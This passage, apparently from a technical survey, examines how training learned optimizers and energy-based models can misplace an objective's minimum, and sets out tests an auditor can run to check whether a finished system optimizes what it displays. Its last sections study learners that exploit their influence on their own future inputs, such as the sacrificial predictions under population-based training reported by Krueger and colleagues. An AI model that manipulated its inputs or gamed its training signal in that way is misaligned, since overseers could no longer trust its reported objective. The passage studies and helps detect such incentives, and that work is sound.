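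Suleymanzade and colleagues try to reduce this loss by changing the targets instead of backpropagating through more steps. Their looped flows carry a hidden state from step to step and detach it each time, as HRM does. But each step also receives a noisy version of the right answer, with less noise than the step before. The early steps can do something useful without solving the whole puzzle, and what they compute is likely to help with the slightly easier task that follows. With TRM's architecture, looped flows scored 58.8% on ARC-AGI-1, where TRM itself had scored 44.6%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 they scored 12.2%, against 7.8% for TRM. They also used more steps at test time than in training and chose among several attempts, so the new targets may not account for the whole gain.

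### How later steps still influence earlier ones

*RecRec* (2026), which applies the same scheme to product recommendations, claims that detachment makes each round learn the same task, "given state, make it better", independently of earlier rounds. This is true of the gradient within a single update, but several links between the rounds remain over many updates.

All the steps usually share their weights. In the quadratic with b = 3.804, the first candidate is 0.62 too low and the last is 0.56 too high, because the five steps share a single b and no one value suits them all. A stop-gradient also fixes a value only for the current update. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains this for a visual model whose training detaches a set of weights. The program recomputes the detached values at every update, and they keep changing because other losses alter the parameters that produce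 them.

If the training candidates come from the model's own runs, later steps also adapt to whatever the earlier ones produce. Suppose a flexible energy function learns to move the candidate from 0 to 1 in the first step. Training then visits only those two points, and the energy surface between and beyond them can have any shape. IRED avoids this by training on points spread around the right answer, but this means it doesn't train on the optimizer's actual path.

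*Controlling Neural Networks via Energy Dissipation* (Moeller, Möllenhoff and Cremers, 2019) trains a network for image reconstruction to choose the direction of each step. It trains the network one iteration at a time, on images reached in the network's own earlier runs. It refreshes this set of images only occasionally, so they lag behind the network's current behaviour.

A carried state can even leak the target. In looped flows, successive steps see the same noise x₀ mixed with the same answer x₁ in different proportions. If the hidden state preserves the earlier mixture, from time s, the next step can compute the answer without solving anything:

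$$x_1=\frac{(1-s)\,x_t-(1-t)\,x_s}{t-s}$$

At test time, the sampler builds each mixture from the model's last estimate, so with the plain sampler the same formula would return that estimate. A model that relied on this shortcut would do very well in training but never improve on its first guess at test time. Suleymanzade's group reports that its models generally don't use it.

Detaching the state between steps makes training ignore later steps only if the targets ignore them too. HRM has an extra output that predicts whether continuing to another segment is worthwhile. The target for this output is the next segment's own prediction of success, so information about later segments reaches earlier ones through the target, although no gradient does. HRM uses this output only to decide when to stop, but a step trained to maximize such a prediction would again be rewarded for what later steps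 do.

Developers can also reintroduce the pressure to distort the surface when they choose between finished models. Suppose 20 runs of slope training put the quadratic's minimum at 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the developer keeps the run with the most accurate five-step answer. A minimum at exactly 1 returns 0.410, which is too low, so the developer keeps the run whose minimum is furthest above 1. That minimum is typically about 1.09 and returns 0.448, because the error in its position offsets part of the shortfall from stopping after five steps.

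One round of selection moves the minimum much less than unrolled training, which moved it to 2.442. But a search that keeps producing variants of the winner could move it further each time, and later experiments on short-sighted learners test whether such incentives persist. Selecting by final accuracy is normal practice. For example, Jolicoeur-Martineau chose TRM's number of recursions by its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme. A developer who wants to keep selection from moving the minimum can choose the weights by their local loss, or by accuracy after the optimizer has converged, and use final accuracy only to set the step size and the number of steps.

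## Keeping the full gradient while varying or constraining the optimizer

Unrolled training put the quadratic's minimum at 2.442 because every run took the same five steps of size 0.1 from the same start. A builder can keep the end-to-end gradient, instead of giving each step its own target, and vary the runs so that no single distortion of the surface works for all of them. The builder can also restrict the energy or the updates to make some distortions impossible.

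### What each kind of variation changes

If training runs of ten and eleven steps both return exactly the right answer, the eleventh step did not move the candidate, so the slope there is zero and the right answer is a stationary point. The straight-line energy can't satisfy this condition because its candidate moves at every step. On the quadratic, where training can move only the minimum, an even mix of 5-step and 50-step runs from 0 puts the minimum at 1.213. That is much closer to the right answer of 1 than the 2.442 produced by 5-step runs alone, but the 5-step runs now return 0.497 and the 50-step runs return 1.207.

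Random starts have a similar effect. If K steps lead to the right answer from every start, they also lead there from the first candidate of any run. K + 1 steps from the original start therefore reach the same answer, so again the extra step does not move the candidate. Nearby starts end there too, so the point must be a minimum rather than a maximum. This works only if training can change the curvature. With the curvature fixed at 1 and starts spread evenly around 0, training still places the quadratic's minimum at 2.442. With a learned curvature, training can reach the previous section's energy 5(y − 1)², which works from every start but is tuned to one step size.

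Random step sizes penalize that kind of tuning. If the step size varies between 0.05 and 0.2, the safest curvature is 8, which leaves at most 60% of the error after each step and at most 8% after five.

Noise in the updates acts like a random start in the middle of a run, pushing candidates off the usual path so that the outer loss also depends on the slopes beside it. Replay stores candidates from earlier runs and continues from them, which lets training cover long runs while differentiating through only a few steps at a time. Training still has to include fresh starts because, as with warm starts, continued runs alone do not prepare a system for a short run from a fresh start.

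The arguments about stationary points assume that the outer loss reaches zero. A real network leaves some error, and varying the runs then only increases the penalty for fitting any one of them.

### Energy-Based Transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) used all five kinds of variation in one system. An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) for language predicts the next token by optimizing a vector with one number for each of the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary. The vector starts as random noise. Each step converts it to probabilities and averages the tokens' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A Transformer takes this average and the preceding text as input and outputs a single energy. The optimizer then moves the vector down the energy's slope. The outer loss is the usual cross-entropy between the final probabilities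 and the true next token.

There are two versions, named after psychologists' distinction between fast (System 1) and slow (System 2) thinking. The System 2 version takes two or three steps, chosen at random, and varies the step size separately for each position in the text. It adds noise and replay, measures the loss only after the last step, and puts no stop-gradient between steps. The System 1 version always takes two steps, with a stop-gradient between them and a loss after each. It learns its step size, doesn't vary it by position, and uses no noise or replay. Its network also receives the step number, so each step has its own landscape.

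The System 1 version therefore uses local supervision, and only System 2 keeps the full gradient. But the paper is inconsistent about System 2, since one passage describes truncated backpropagation, while the appendix tutorial uses "truncation" to mean measuring the loss only at the end. The group could not train stably with more than three steps.

They also found that a smaller step size led to energies with larger gradients, the same compensation as in Nijkamp's image models. Varying the step size should make this compensation less useful, and the ablations support that. The group tested small System 2 models on closing brackets correctly and measured how much perplexity fell with extra computation. "Best of several" means running the optimizer from several random starts and keeping the answer with the lowest energy.

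| Training | Gain from more steps | Gain from more steps and best of several |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Without random step sizes | −1.47% | 0.19% |
| Without random step counts | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| Without noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without replay | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Without random step sizes or random step counts, more steps gave no benefit. Removing noise or replay roughly doubled the gain from more steps but slightly reduced the combined gain. Gladstone and colleagues explain that noise makes the model explore more of the surface, which helps when choosing between candidates but not when following one path. The differences in the combined gain are only one or two points, and the group used a single random seed for all its experiments. The table also gives relative gains, so a model with a poor first prediction could score well because it had more to correct.

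### What the extra steps and the scaling rates show

The paper's main result on extra computation is an improvement of up to 29% on language tasks, compared with none for an ordinary Transformer. An ordinary Transformer can't spend more computation on a token because it makes each prediction in one pass. The comparison also doesn't show whether a larger Transformer would have used the same computation better. The paper measures the gain against the fewest evaluations that give a valid prediction, so the gain can come from steps that training already included.

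In an online discussion of *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), a user asked whether a model trained with three steps could use more at test time. One of the authors replied that they had seen no benefit from extra steps but had not tried making the steps smaller as well. Repeated runs helped on images with more noise than in training, where Energy-Based Transformers did best when run three times in a row on their own output. They reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.29, against 19.56 for a diffusion model that used a hundred times as many passes.

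The claimed "up to 35%" faster scaling refers to how quickly the error falls as some resource grows, not the error at a given size. The advantage was large when scaling training data and small when scaling computation. Many of these experiments are not evidence for the full gradient because they used System 1 models. In a direct comparison, System 2 models improved at the same rate as System 1 models or slightly faster, but had a higher error at the sizes tested.

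On equal data, an EBT with two steps needs about 6.66 times the training computation of an ordinary Transformer. *Transformers Energized*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an EBT needs about ten times the computation to reach equal perplexity and improves only 3% faster per added unit of computation. If both trends continued, each tenfold increase in computation would close only about 3% of that tenfold gap, so catching up would take more than 30 such increases. Nobody can measure a 3% difference in the rate of improvement precisely enough to forecast that far, but the figures give little reason to expect an advantage at any practical size.

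EBTs may still generalize better. In one comparison, the EBT had worse perplexity than the Transformer on text like its training data (33.43 against 31.36) but better perplexity on three of four other tasks. The EBT paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. But ten months after the paper's release, Rudraraju wrote in *Energy-Based Transformers* that no independent laboratory had published a replication.

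### Whether a lower energy means a better answer

Gladstone's group describe the energy as a verifier that scores how well a prediction fits its context, but the outer loss doesn't directly train it to be one. The loss depends on the energy's slopes at the points where the optimizer takes its steps, and it has no term comparing the energies of two finished answers. Adding any function of the context alone to the energy would leave every slope, and so the loss, unchanged. The paper shows that predictable words such as "the" tend to get lower energies than surprising ones, even though nothing in the loss requires it. But this compares energies across different contexts, whereas a verifier has to rank candidates for the same context.

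The evidence on ranking comes from choosing the lowest-energy candidate from a set. On the bracket task, choosing among five candidates improved perplexity by 4% to 8% early in training and by 10% to 14% later. This trend did not appear on the other benchmarks. For models trained on less data, choosing among ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than choosing among two, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad answer with a low energy, though this problem shrank with more training. The energy is therefore somewhat informative about quality, but these results do not show that the right answer usually has the lowest energy. Computing the energy of every token in the vocabulary would test this directly for language, but the paper reports no such test.

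It also doesn't test whether right answers are minima. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* (2026) tested this for a different kind of model, whose slope had a prescribed direction around each training molecule. The paper ran 500 steps of gradient descent from each of 1,000 real molecules. It also measured the slope along paths towards real molecules, where the slope pointed towards the molecules and was almost zero once it reached them.

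EBTs are known to do poorly on inputs with many right answers. When Gladstone and colleagues trained them to generate images from captions, the images were often blurry. They think this is because the training method pushes the energy towards a single bowl around all the matching images. The same result can occur with random starts. If 1 and −1 are equally good answers, the start doesn't indicate which one the training example will show, so the best output under squared error is 0 from every start, even though 0 is not a right answer.

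### Energies that are convex in the answer

A builder can also design the network so that its energy is guaranteed to form a single bowl. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and it stays convex after applying a convex function that never decreases, such as max(0, ·). A network that processes the answer only through these operations has an energy that is convex in the answer, however complicated its dependence on the input.

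Every local minimum of a convex energy is global, but a convex energy may have no minimum, as with the straight line −3y. Adding a term (μ/2)‖y‖² with μ > 0 guarantees exactly one minimum, because the energy then curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. With a small enough step size α, each step multiplies the distance between two runs from different starts by at most 1 − αμ.

As with the quadratic, the builder has to measure the outer loss on a converged answer to put the minimum in the right place. Amos and Yarats note that the gradient of a convex problem's solution is easy to analyse and compute when it exists and is unique, so implicit differentiation works well here.

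The loss in accuracy from using a convex energy depends on the task, as Belanger's group found with phrases and depth images. A convex energy is no higher at the midpoint of two answers than the average of its values at those answers, so 1 and −1 can't both have lower energy than 0.

### Updates that have to descend

Moeller's group put the restriction on the updates instead. They wanted to reconstruct an image u from measurements f when the physics of the scanner, a matrix A, is known. The energy E(u) = ½‖Au − f‖² is fixed and measures how badly the image explains the measurements. A trained network proposes the direction d of each step, and the program then projects it onto the directions that satisfy

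$$\langle d,\nabla E(u)\rangle\ \ge\ \zeta\,\lVert\nabla E(u)\rVert$$

for a fixed ζ > 0. If the gradient is (1, 0), ζ is 0.1 and the network proposes (−1, 2), the projection changes this to (0.1, 2). The program subtracts d from the current image, so the step goes mostly sideways and slightly downhill. A line search shortens it until the energy falls by enough.

Moeller and colleagues prove that the energy then never rises and its gradient goes to zero, if E is smooth and grows without limit far from the origin and the network is continuous. If E is strictly convex, the run converges to E's only minimum. None of this depends on what the network learned, so the guarantee also covers inputs unlike the training data. A tighter version limits the angle between the step and the true gradient and bounds the number of steps. In the worst case, allowing an angle of 45° doubles the number of steps.

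A guarantee this strong limits the network's influence. With a strictly convex energy, every converged run ends at the same image, so training affects only the path and any answer taken before convergence. The network has more influence when many answers have the same energy. In a toy problem where two numbers had to add up to 5, it learned to guide the optimizer to the solutions nearest the training data.

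Stopping early is often necessary because, with noisy measurements, plain gradient descent on such an energy typically improves the image for a while and then fills it with noise, even though the energy keeps falling. Further steps can therefore make the image worse without violating the guarantee.

The paper's example of a scanned walnut shows that the constraint can preserve features absent from the training data. The group trained networks only on a walnut without defects and then added a small blob to the scan. An unconstrained network produced the cleanest image, with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, so average accuracy would have favoured it, but it erased the blob, the one feature a doctor would look for. The constrained network kept the blob.

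Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, kept end-to-end training for unrolled networks, in which every layer is a learned update, and added a constraint for each step. In a toy problem, an ordinary unrolled network moved in various directions, then jumped close to the solution in its last one or two layers. When they disturbed its third step, it ended further from the solution than it had started.

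Their constraint requires each layer to shrink either the gradient of the objective or the distance to the solution y\*. The second form is

$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert y_l-y^*\rVert-(1-\epsilon)\lVert y_{l-1}-y^*\rVert\big]\le 0$$

where y_l is the output of layer l and ε sets the required progress. Training adds a penalty for each layer and raises its weight as long as that layer breaks the constraint. It also adds noise between layers, so that a layer can't rely on the exact path before it. Hadou and colleagues prove that the network then reaches a region near the solution again and again on problems like those in training. On other problems, the guarantee weakens as they become less like the training problems. The constraint holds on average, so a single run can still go the wrong way. The group report better performance and robustness for two applications, one of them filling in missing parts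 of images, so the constraint need not reduce accuracy.

Other researchers check each step at test time and, if it fails, take a step of the classical algorithm instead. This protects individual runs, but it requires a descent criterion that the program can compute without knowing the answer.

These constraints are less useful when training also learns the energy. Gradient descent lowers the straight-line energy −3y at every step, so requiring the energy to fall does not correct that energy's shape. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) modifies a GPT-style language model so that its inference step moves tokens over an energy landscape, and proves that this movement is gradient descent under certain conditions. The proof does not establish where the energy's minima lie.

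Even requiring each step to move closer to the right answer is not enough if training uses a single path. With the quadratic's minimum at 2.442, all five steps from 0 meet this requirement because each moves closer to the answer, 1. A sixth step would overshoot to 1.144. Starting on the far side of the answer reveals the error, since a step from 1.5 moves away from 1, to 1.594. Adding this constraint to a learned energy therefore also requires random starts or noise that put candidates on every side of the answer.

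### Which methods secure which properties

The entries in the table below apply to inputs like those in training, except for the guarantee from Moeller's group. The convex rows assume an energy with a minimum curvature and a small enough step size. The table includes slope training, from the previous section, for comparison.

| Method | The right answer is a minimum | The answer does not depend on the start | Extra steps do no harm |
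|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling one fixed run | No | No | No |
| Random step counts | Stationary, if consecutive counts all give zero loss | Only for the trained start | Yes, under the same condition |
| Random starts | Yes, if every start gives zero loss | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, at the trained step size |
| Energy-Based Transformers (System 2) | Encouraged, not tested | Encouraged, not guaranteed | No benefit found beyond the trained number of steps |
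| Convex energy, trained through a few steps | No | Only after enough steps | No |
| Convex energy, trained on converged answers | Yes, as far as the network fits the data | Yes, at convergence | Yes |
| Known energy with forced descent (Moeller) | Only if the known energy has its minimum there | Yes at convergence, if the energy is strictly convex | The energy never rises, but the image can get worse |
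| Descent constraint on each layer (Hadou) | Approximately and on average, for the given objective | On average, for starts like those in training | On average, within the trained layers |
| Slope training | Yes, where the slope matches its target | Only if there is no other valley | Yes, near the right answer |

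## Testing whether a finished system optimizes what it displays

Someone judging a finished system can run its optimizer under new conditions and compare the results with what the displayed objective implies, even if they don't know how its developers trained it. The six tests in the table are ordered roughly from least to most computation. Checking the remaining gradient takes a single gradient computation, while swapping a part may require training a new part.

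The last column gives results for the quadratic system from earlier sections, which takes five steps of size 0.1 from 0. The correct answer is 1, but unrolled training put the minimum of the system's objective at 2.442.

| Test | What to run | Result on the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gradient | The inner objective's gradient at the returned answer | Size 1.442, at an answer of 1.000 |
| More steps | The same optimizer for much longer | 1.590 after 10 steps, 2.429 after 50 |
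| Different starts | The usual number of steps from other points | 1.590 from a start of 1 |
| Different optimizer | Another method on the same objective | Newton's method returns 2.442 |
| Ranking | The objective's value for several candidate answers to one input | 2 scores better than 1 |
| Swapped part | A separately trained objective or start in place of the learned one | With an objective whose minimum is at 1, five steps give 0.410 |

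Every test exposes the misplaced minimum. Running ten steps gives the same result as starting from 1, because a run from 1 continues the original run. Real systems can pass some of these tests and fail others.

### The remaining gradient

The size of a gradient means little by itself. If a developer multiplies the energy by 10 and divides the step size by 10, the optimizer behaves exactly as before, but the gradient is ten times as large. A more useful measure is how far one more step would move the answer, which is 0.144 here. Dividing the gradient by the curvature also estimates the distance to the stationary point. On the quadratic this estimate is exact, at 1.442. On a nearly flat surface with curvature 0.01, a gradient of only 0.01 would mean the minimum is one unit away.

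If constraints limit the answer, the auditor should leave out the part of the gradient that the constraints block. For example, in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) built puzzle solvers that descend a learned energy over a hidden state. The solvers keep this state on a sphere, so the team measured only the part of the gradient tangent to the sphere.

Passing the test shows that the output is near a stationary point. That point could be a maximum or a saddle, which the curvature would reveal, or a minimum at a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues note that such systems can settle on wrong answers, so they add a loss that trains the state to settle when the answer is right and to keep moving when it is wrong. At test time, they stop when the gradient is small. In their system, a small gradient is therefore partly a learned prediction of correctness, and it may be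 less reliable on unfamiliar puzzles.

### Many more steps

A longer run shows whether the optimizer stays at its answer. The auditor should record every step, because a system can reach the right answer and then leave it, as in the quadratic example, which is right only at step 5. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) distinguishes the loop at which a looped transformer's answer first becomes correct from the loop from which it stays correct, which can come later. Looped transformers apply the same block of layers repeatedly.

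Looped models have no displayed objective, but they show how extra steps can go wrong. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tracked the internal states of four language models for 128 loops on mathematics questions. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a modified Llama settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting. Drift doesn't prove that the answers get worse, so an auditor should also measure accuracy.

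Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, did this for small networks that track the combined effect of a list of shuffles. One training schedule used about 8 loops for lists of 32 shuffles, and networks trained this way were 69% accurate with 8 loops, 97% with 16 and 78% with 48. An auditor who only doubled the loops would have seen the improvement but not the later decline. On another task, accuracy fell from 75% with 8 loops to 5% with 48. Networks trained with more loops were more stable.

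### Different starts and path independence

A system is *path independent* if its final answer does not depend on where the optimizer started. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure this property in equilibrium models, which apply a learned update until the hidden state settles. The paper's definition also includes systems that end in the same repeating cycle from every start.

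Their measure, the asymptotic alignment score, reuses the end point of one input as the start for another:

$$\mathrm{AA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(z^*(x_i;z_0),\ z^*(x_i;z^*_j)\big)$$

Here z\*(x; s) is the state the system reaches for input x from start s, z₀ is the usual start, and z\*_j is the state it reaches for a different input j. A score of 1 means the final states of the two runs point in the same direction.

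To check the score, Anil's group searched for the most damaging starting points. On mazes larger than those in training, a network with a score of 1.00 was 100% accurate, and the search changed neither number. A network with a score of 0.32 was 87% accurate from its usual starting point and 0% from the one the search found.

The score also predicted which networks would benefit from extra computation. Path-independent networks generally became more accurate with more iterations, especially on harder problems. Path-dependent networks got worse when run for more iterations than in training, even on problems of the sizes seen in training. To test whether path independence was the cause, the group retrained 12 networks on the task of computing the running parity of a string of bits. Training with random starts for half of the examples, or with a random number of iterations, raised both the score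 and the accuracy. Adding a penalty on path independence lowered both.

For individual inputs, agreement between runs from different starts was also strongly related to whether the answer was correct. A user who doesn't know the right answer can therefore run the system twice from different starts and treat disagreement as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

But a path-independent system can still be wrong. After 50 steps, the quadratic returns nearly 2.442 from any start in the usual range. After five steps, it returns 1.000 from 0 and 1.590 from 1. The alignment score would not show this difference, because it compares only directions and both numbers are positive. An auditor should therefore also measure the distance between the answers after the number of steps the system uses in practice.

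Zhang's group found the score much less useful for predicting which networks would handle longer inputs. They trained 16 networks on each of three tasks and took all the measurements on inputs of familiar length. The rank correlation between the alignment score and accuracy on longer inputs was 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21. How much of a familiar input the network solved within its usual number of loops correlated more strongly with that accuracy, at 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58.

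The negative value comes from a task that many of the networks never properly learned. It is probably negative because a failed network can reach the same wrong answer from every starting point. This does not contradict the hypothesis of Anil and colleagues, which covers only models that fit their training data.

### A different optimizer

The easiest way to run this test is to change the step size. With steps of 0.05, the quadratic returns 0.552 instead of 1 after five steps. A slower method may not have finished by then, so the auditor should also run both methods until the objective stops falling. Newton's method, which jumps to the stationary point of a quadratic approximation, needs only one step here.

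If several optimizers agree at convergence, the answer probably comes from the objective rather than from one update rule. The agreement is weaker evidence if they all start at the same point, because they may settle in the same local minimum. A sampler that covers a wide region reduces this risk, but it may also find a low value that the deployed optimizer would never reach. Such a value is a fault in the objective, though it need not affect the system's answers.

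### Whether a better score means a better answer

For this test, the auditor collects several candidate answers to the same input and checks whether those with lower energy are closer to the right one. The result can depend on the choice of candidates. On the quadratic, the candidates 0, 0.5 and 1 have energies of 2.98, 1.89 and 1.04, which is the correct order. An auditor who took candidates only from the optimizer's path would also see a perfect ranking. But the candidates 1, 1.5 and 2 have energies of 1.04, 0.44 and 0.10, which is the reverse of the correct order.

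The risk also exists outside unrolled training. Like IRED, *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025) adds a contrastive loss because its diffusion loss alone does not guarantee that the right answer has the lowest energy.

Ranking also needs its own test because choosing among restarts and taking more steps are separate uses of extra computation, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out. A system can benefit from one but not the other, as Gladstone and colleagues found for models trained without random step counts.

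Chen and colleagues use the energy to rank several solutions, and their system returns the one with the lowest energy. If this improves accuracy, the energy is good at ranking the system's own outputs. But those outputs all come from descending the same energy, so the auditor should also test the ranking on wrong answers from elsewhere, such as a correct solution with a few entries changed.

### Swapping in a part from outside

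If an objective's name describes it accurately, another objective with the same meaning should work in its place. The auditor has to leave the rest of the system unchanged, because retraining would let the other layers adapt to the replacement, as they did when language models learned to work with gradient ascent.

On the quadratic, an objective with its minimum at 1 falls short after five optimizer steps but works if the optimizer runs long enough. The learned objective did well in five steps only because its minimum was in the wrong place.

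If a system learns its starting point, the auditor can replace that point with an untrained one, and can also read out the answer before any optimization steps. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes language models that refine a first guess until it settles. By the end of training, the first guess already included most of the effect of refinement, and it was better than the output of larger standard Transformers. A system like this can easily pass the gradient and extra-step tests, because its optimizer starts almost where it ends.

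A failed swap is harder to interpret. Parts trained together may use units or internal codes that separately trained parts don't share, so the new part may fail for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The test works best for quantities defined outside the system, such as a distance in metres.

### Two equal minima and a learned start

Some systems pass most of these tests even though training chose the answer. Suppose the inner objective is

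$$E(y)=\tfrac14\,(y^2-1)^2$$

The objective is zero at −1 and 1 and higher everywhere else. It might represent the cost of driving around an obstacle on the left or on the right. Training can change only the starting point, not the objective, and the outer loss is lowest at 1. A learned starting point of 0.8 is enough, because 50 steps of size 0.1 from there lead to 1.000.

The gradient at this answer is zero, so further steps leave it unchanged. Newton's method from 0.8 also reaches 1. No candidate has a lower energy, though −1 would tie if the auditor included it. Trying other starts reveals the choice between the two minima only if the starts are different enough. Any start between 0 and 3 leads to 1, while −0.8 leads to −1. The alignment score would be a perfect 1 if the right answer to every test input were 1, since no input would then supply a start on the other side of 0. Newton's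 method jumps to −1 from 0.5, so changing the optimizer can also reveal the other minimum by luck.

This system minimizes the objective it displays, but that objective doesn't explain why it returned 1 and not −1. Something similar happens in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the puzzle solver from the section on local supervision. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* found that the model's state can settle at several points, some of which give false solutions. The model usually stays at the first one it reaches, which tends to be the one closest to where it started.

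### False alarms

A large remaining gradient can be harmless when a later layer reads the answer from a hidden state. One equilibrium model that Anil's group trained on mazes was still far from settled on familiar inputs. Another update would have changed its state by 11.83, compared with 1.4 for a similar model. Yet its alignment score was 0.96 and its accuracy was 99.96%. Another network ended in a different repeating cycle with each of two solvers, but was over 99.9% accurate with both.

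Early stopping can also be a deliberate form of regularization. Suppose an instrument measures a quantity whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and its noise has variance 1.442. The inner objective is ½(y − f)², where f is the reading. The best estimate of the true value is f/2.442, and five gradient steps of size 0.1 from y = 0 return that estimate. Its average squared error is 0.59. Running to convergence would return f itself and raise the error to 1.44.

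If the reading is 2.442, this system has the same objective, path and output as the trained quadratic. It also gives the same results on the first five tests, although no training has distorted anything. A penalty on distance from the start doesn't distinguish the two systems either, since it would move both minima to 1.

The auditor can distinguish the trained system from the instrument by comparing many inputs with the same right answer. When the true value is 1, the instrument's readings vary but average 1, while the minimum of the trained system's objective is at 2.442 every time. Both systems return something other than the minimum of their objective, but only the trained system's objective is wrong on average.

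### What tests on known inputs can miss

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped networks until all were 100% accurate on inputs of the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and from 10% to 95% even among networks that differed only in their random seed.

Tests near the end of the run could not separate the good networks from the bad ones. For example, the group skipped a single loop in the 50 networks that had solved enough of the longer inputs, and every solved answer stayed correct. They prove that this has to happen. Once the state has settled, another loop changes nothing, so skipping it gives no information about the earlier computation. They recommend measuring when each part of the answer becomes final and how that time grows with input length.

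Similarly, a system with the two-minimum objective could start at 0.8 on every test input but at −0.8 on some rare input. Trying distant starts on an ordinary input would show that the optimizer can reach −1, but not which inputs lead it there.

Testing a planner on known inputs can also miss errors that its optimizer will find later. Amos and Yarats first tried to train a controller for simulated walking and running on stored data alone. When run, the controller soon reached situations the data didn't cover and failed, apparently because it had found places where the learned model overestimated the reward. They then collected new data with the controller and kept updating the model, so that it could learn from the situations its own planner produced.

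## Whether shaping amounts to an incentive to steer

Unrolled training adjusts the network's slope at an early step according to where the later steps take the candidate. The claim that this gives the network an incentive to steer its optimizer can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The training signal rewards influence over later steps | The gradient contains terms that link a step to losses measured at later steps |
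| Influence | The trained network has that influence | Changing an early step, or training without those terms, changes the later results |
| Choice | The network represents possible outcomes and selects its output for the outcome it leads to | Editing the network's representation of an outcome changes its output to suit |

Landscape shaping shows that training rewarded a network for its effect on the optimizer's result, but not that the network chose that result. In the quadratic trained for five steps, outer training rewarded the learned minimum b for bringing the fifth candidate to the right answer, which it does. But b is a single number and can't represent an outcome, so outer training did all the selecting. A large network might select outcomes itself, but steering the optimizer well wouldn't be enough to prove that it does.

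Experiments on Transformers have measured a case in which credit leads to influence. Later positions in a text can use the values a Transformer computes at earlier ones, so ordinary training also rewards computations that help later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained networks without the gradients that carry this reward, which is similar to putting stop-gradients between refinement steps. In their synthetic task, the network receives a random number x at each position. With probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it must return x itself. A two-layer network does much better if it computes each sine in advance, although the sine is useless for the current answer.

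With ordinary training, the loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. Without the gradients from later positions, it was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. On real text, small models such as GPT-2 performed only slightly worse when trained without these gradients. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

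Wu, Morris and Levine suggest that the larger models are "planning for the future", but the experiment measures influence. On the synthetic task, the network learned to store the sine even when p was 0.01, which left a 90% chance that no later position would use it. A fixed habit of storing sines would explain this result without the network choosing among outcomes.

### Learners that exploited their effect on their own inputs

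Removing the credit from the loss does not always remove the influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose behaviour changes the data they receive later. It calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. All three terms describe performance and behaviour, so even a pursued incentive does not show that the learner chose the behaviour.

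They built two simple tests in which a learner can gain by sacrificing its present score. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean 0, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now, so it lowers the total error over time if the other number's variance is normally above 0.25.

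The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger's group trained the agent on the current reward alone, so it was meant to defect.

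Learners given ordinary gradient training passed both tests almost every time. The group then added an outer loop called population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, PBT replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the learning rates. It ranks learners only by their loss or reward at the last of those steps. With PBT and a large population, learners often failed both tests, making the sacrificial prediction in the first and cooperating in the second. Larger populations (up to 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals T made failure more common.

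### Why a short-sighted inner loss was not enough

*Partial Agency* (Abram Demski, 2019) explains why ordinary supervised training should pass such tests. A predictor's weights can affect its loss legitimately, through the quality of the current prediction, and illegitimately, through that prediction's effect on later questions. Ordinary training optimizes only through the first route, as if there were a stop-gradient on the second. Demski calls this partial agency because the learner leaves some of its possible influence unused.

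Suppose a network gives a slightly less accurate answer that makes a later question easier. When the later question arrives, the gradient strengthens whatever weights produce the easy answer. It does not specially strengthen the weights that made the question easy, which have already been penalized for the lost accuracy. Manipulation could still arise if the same weights happened to do both, but Demski expects this to be fragile, because other weights can produce the easy answer without incurring the earlier penalty.

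The first unit test matches this account closely, because its two predictions are separate parameters. The gradient for the sacrificial prediction pulls it back towards 0, and the smaller error on the other number doesn't affect that gradient. PBT, however, copies both parameters together, so a learner that benefits from its earlier sacrifice passes on the sacrificial prediction too, even though no gradient rewarded it.

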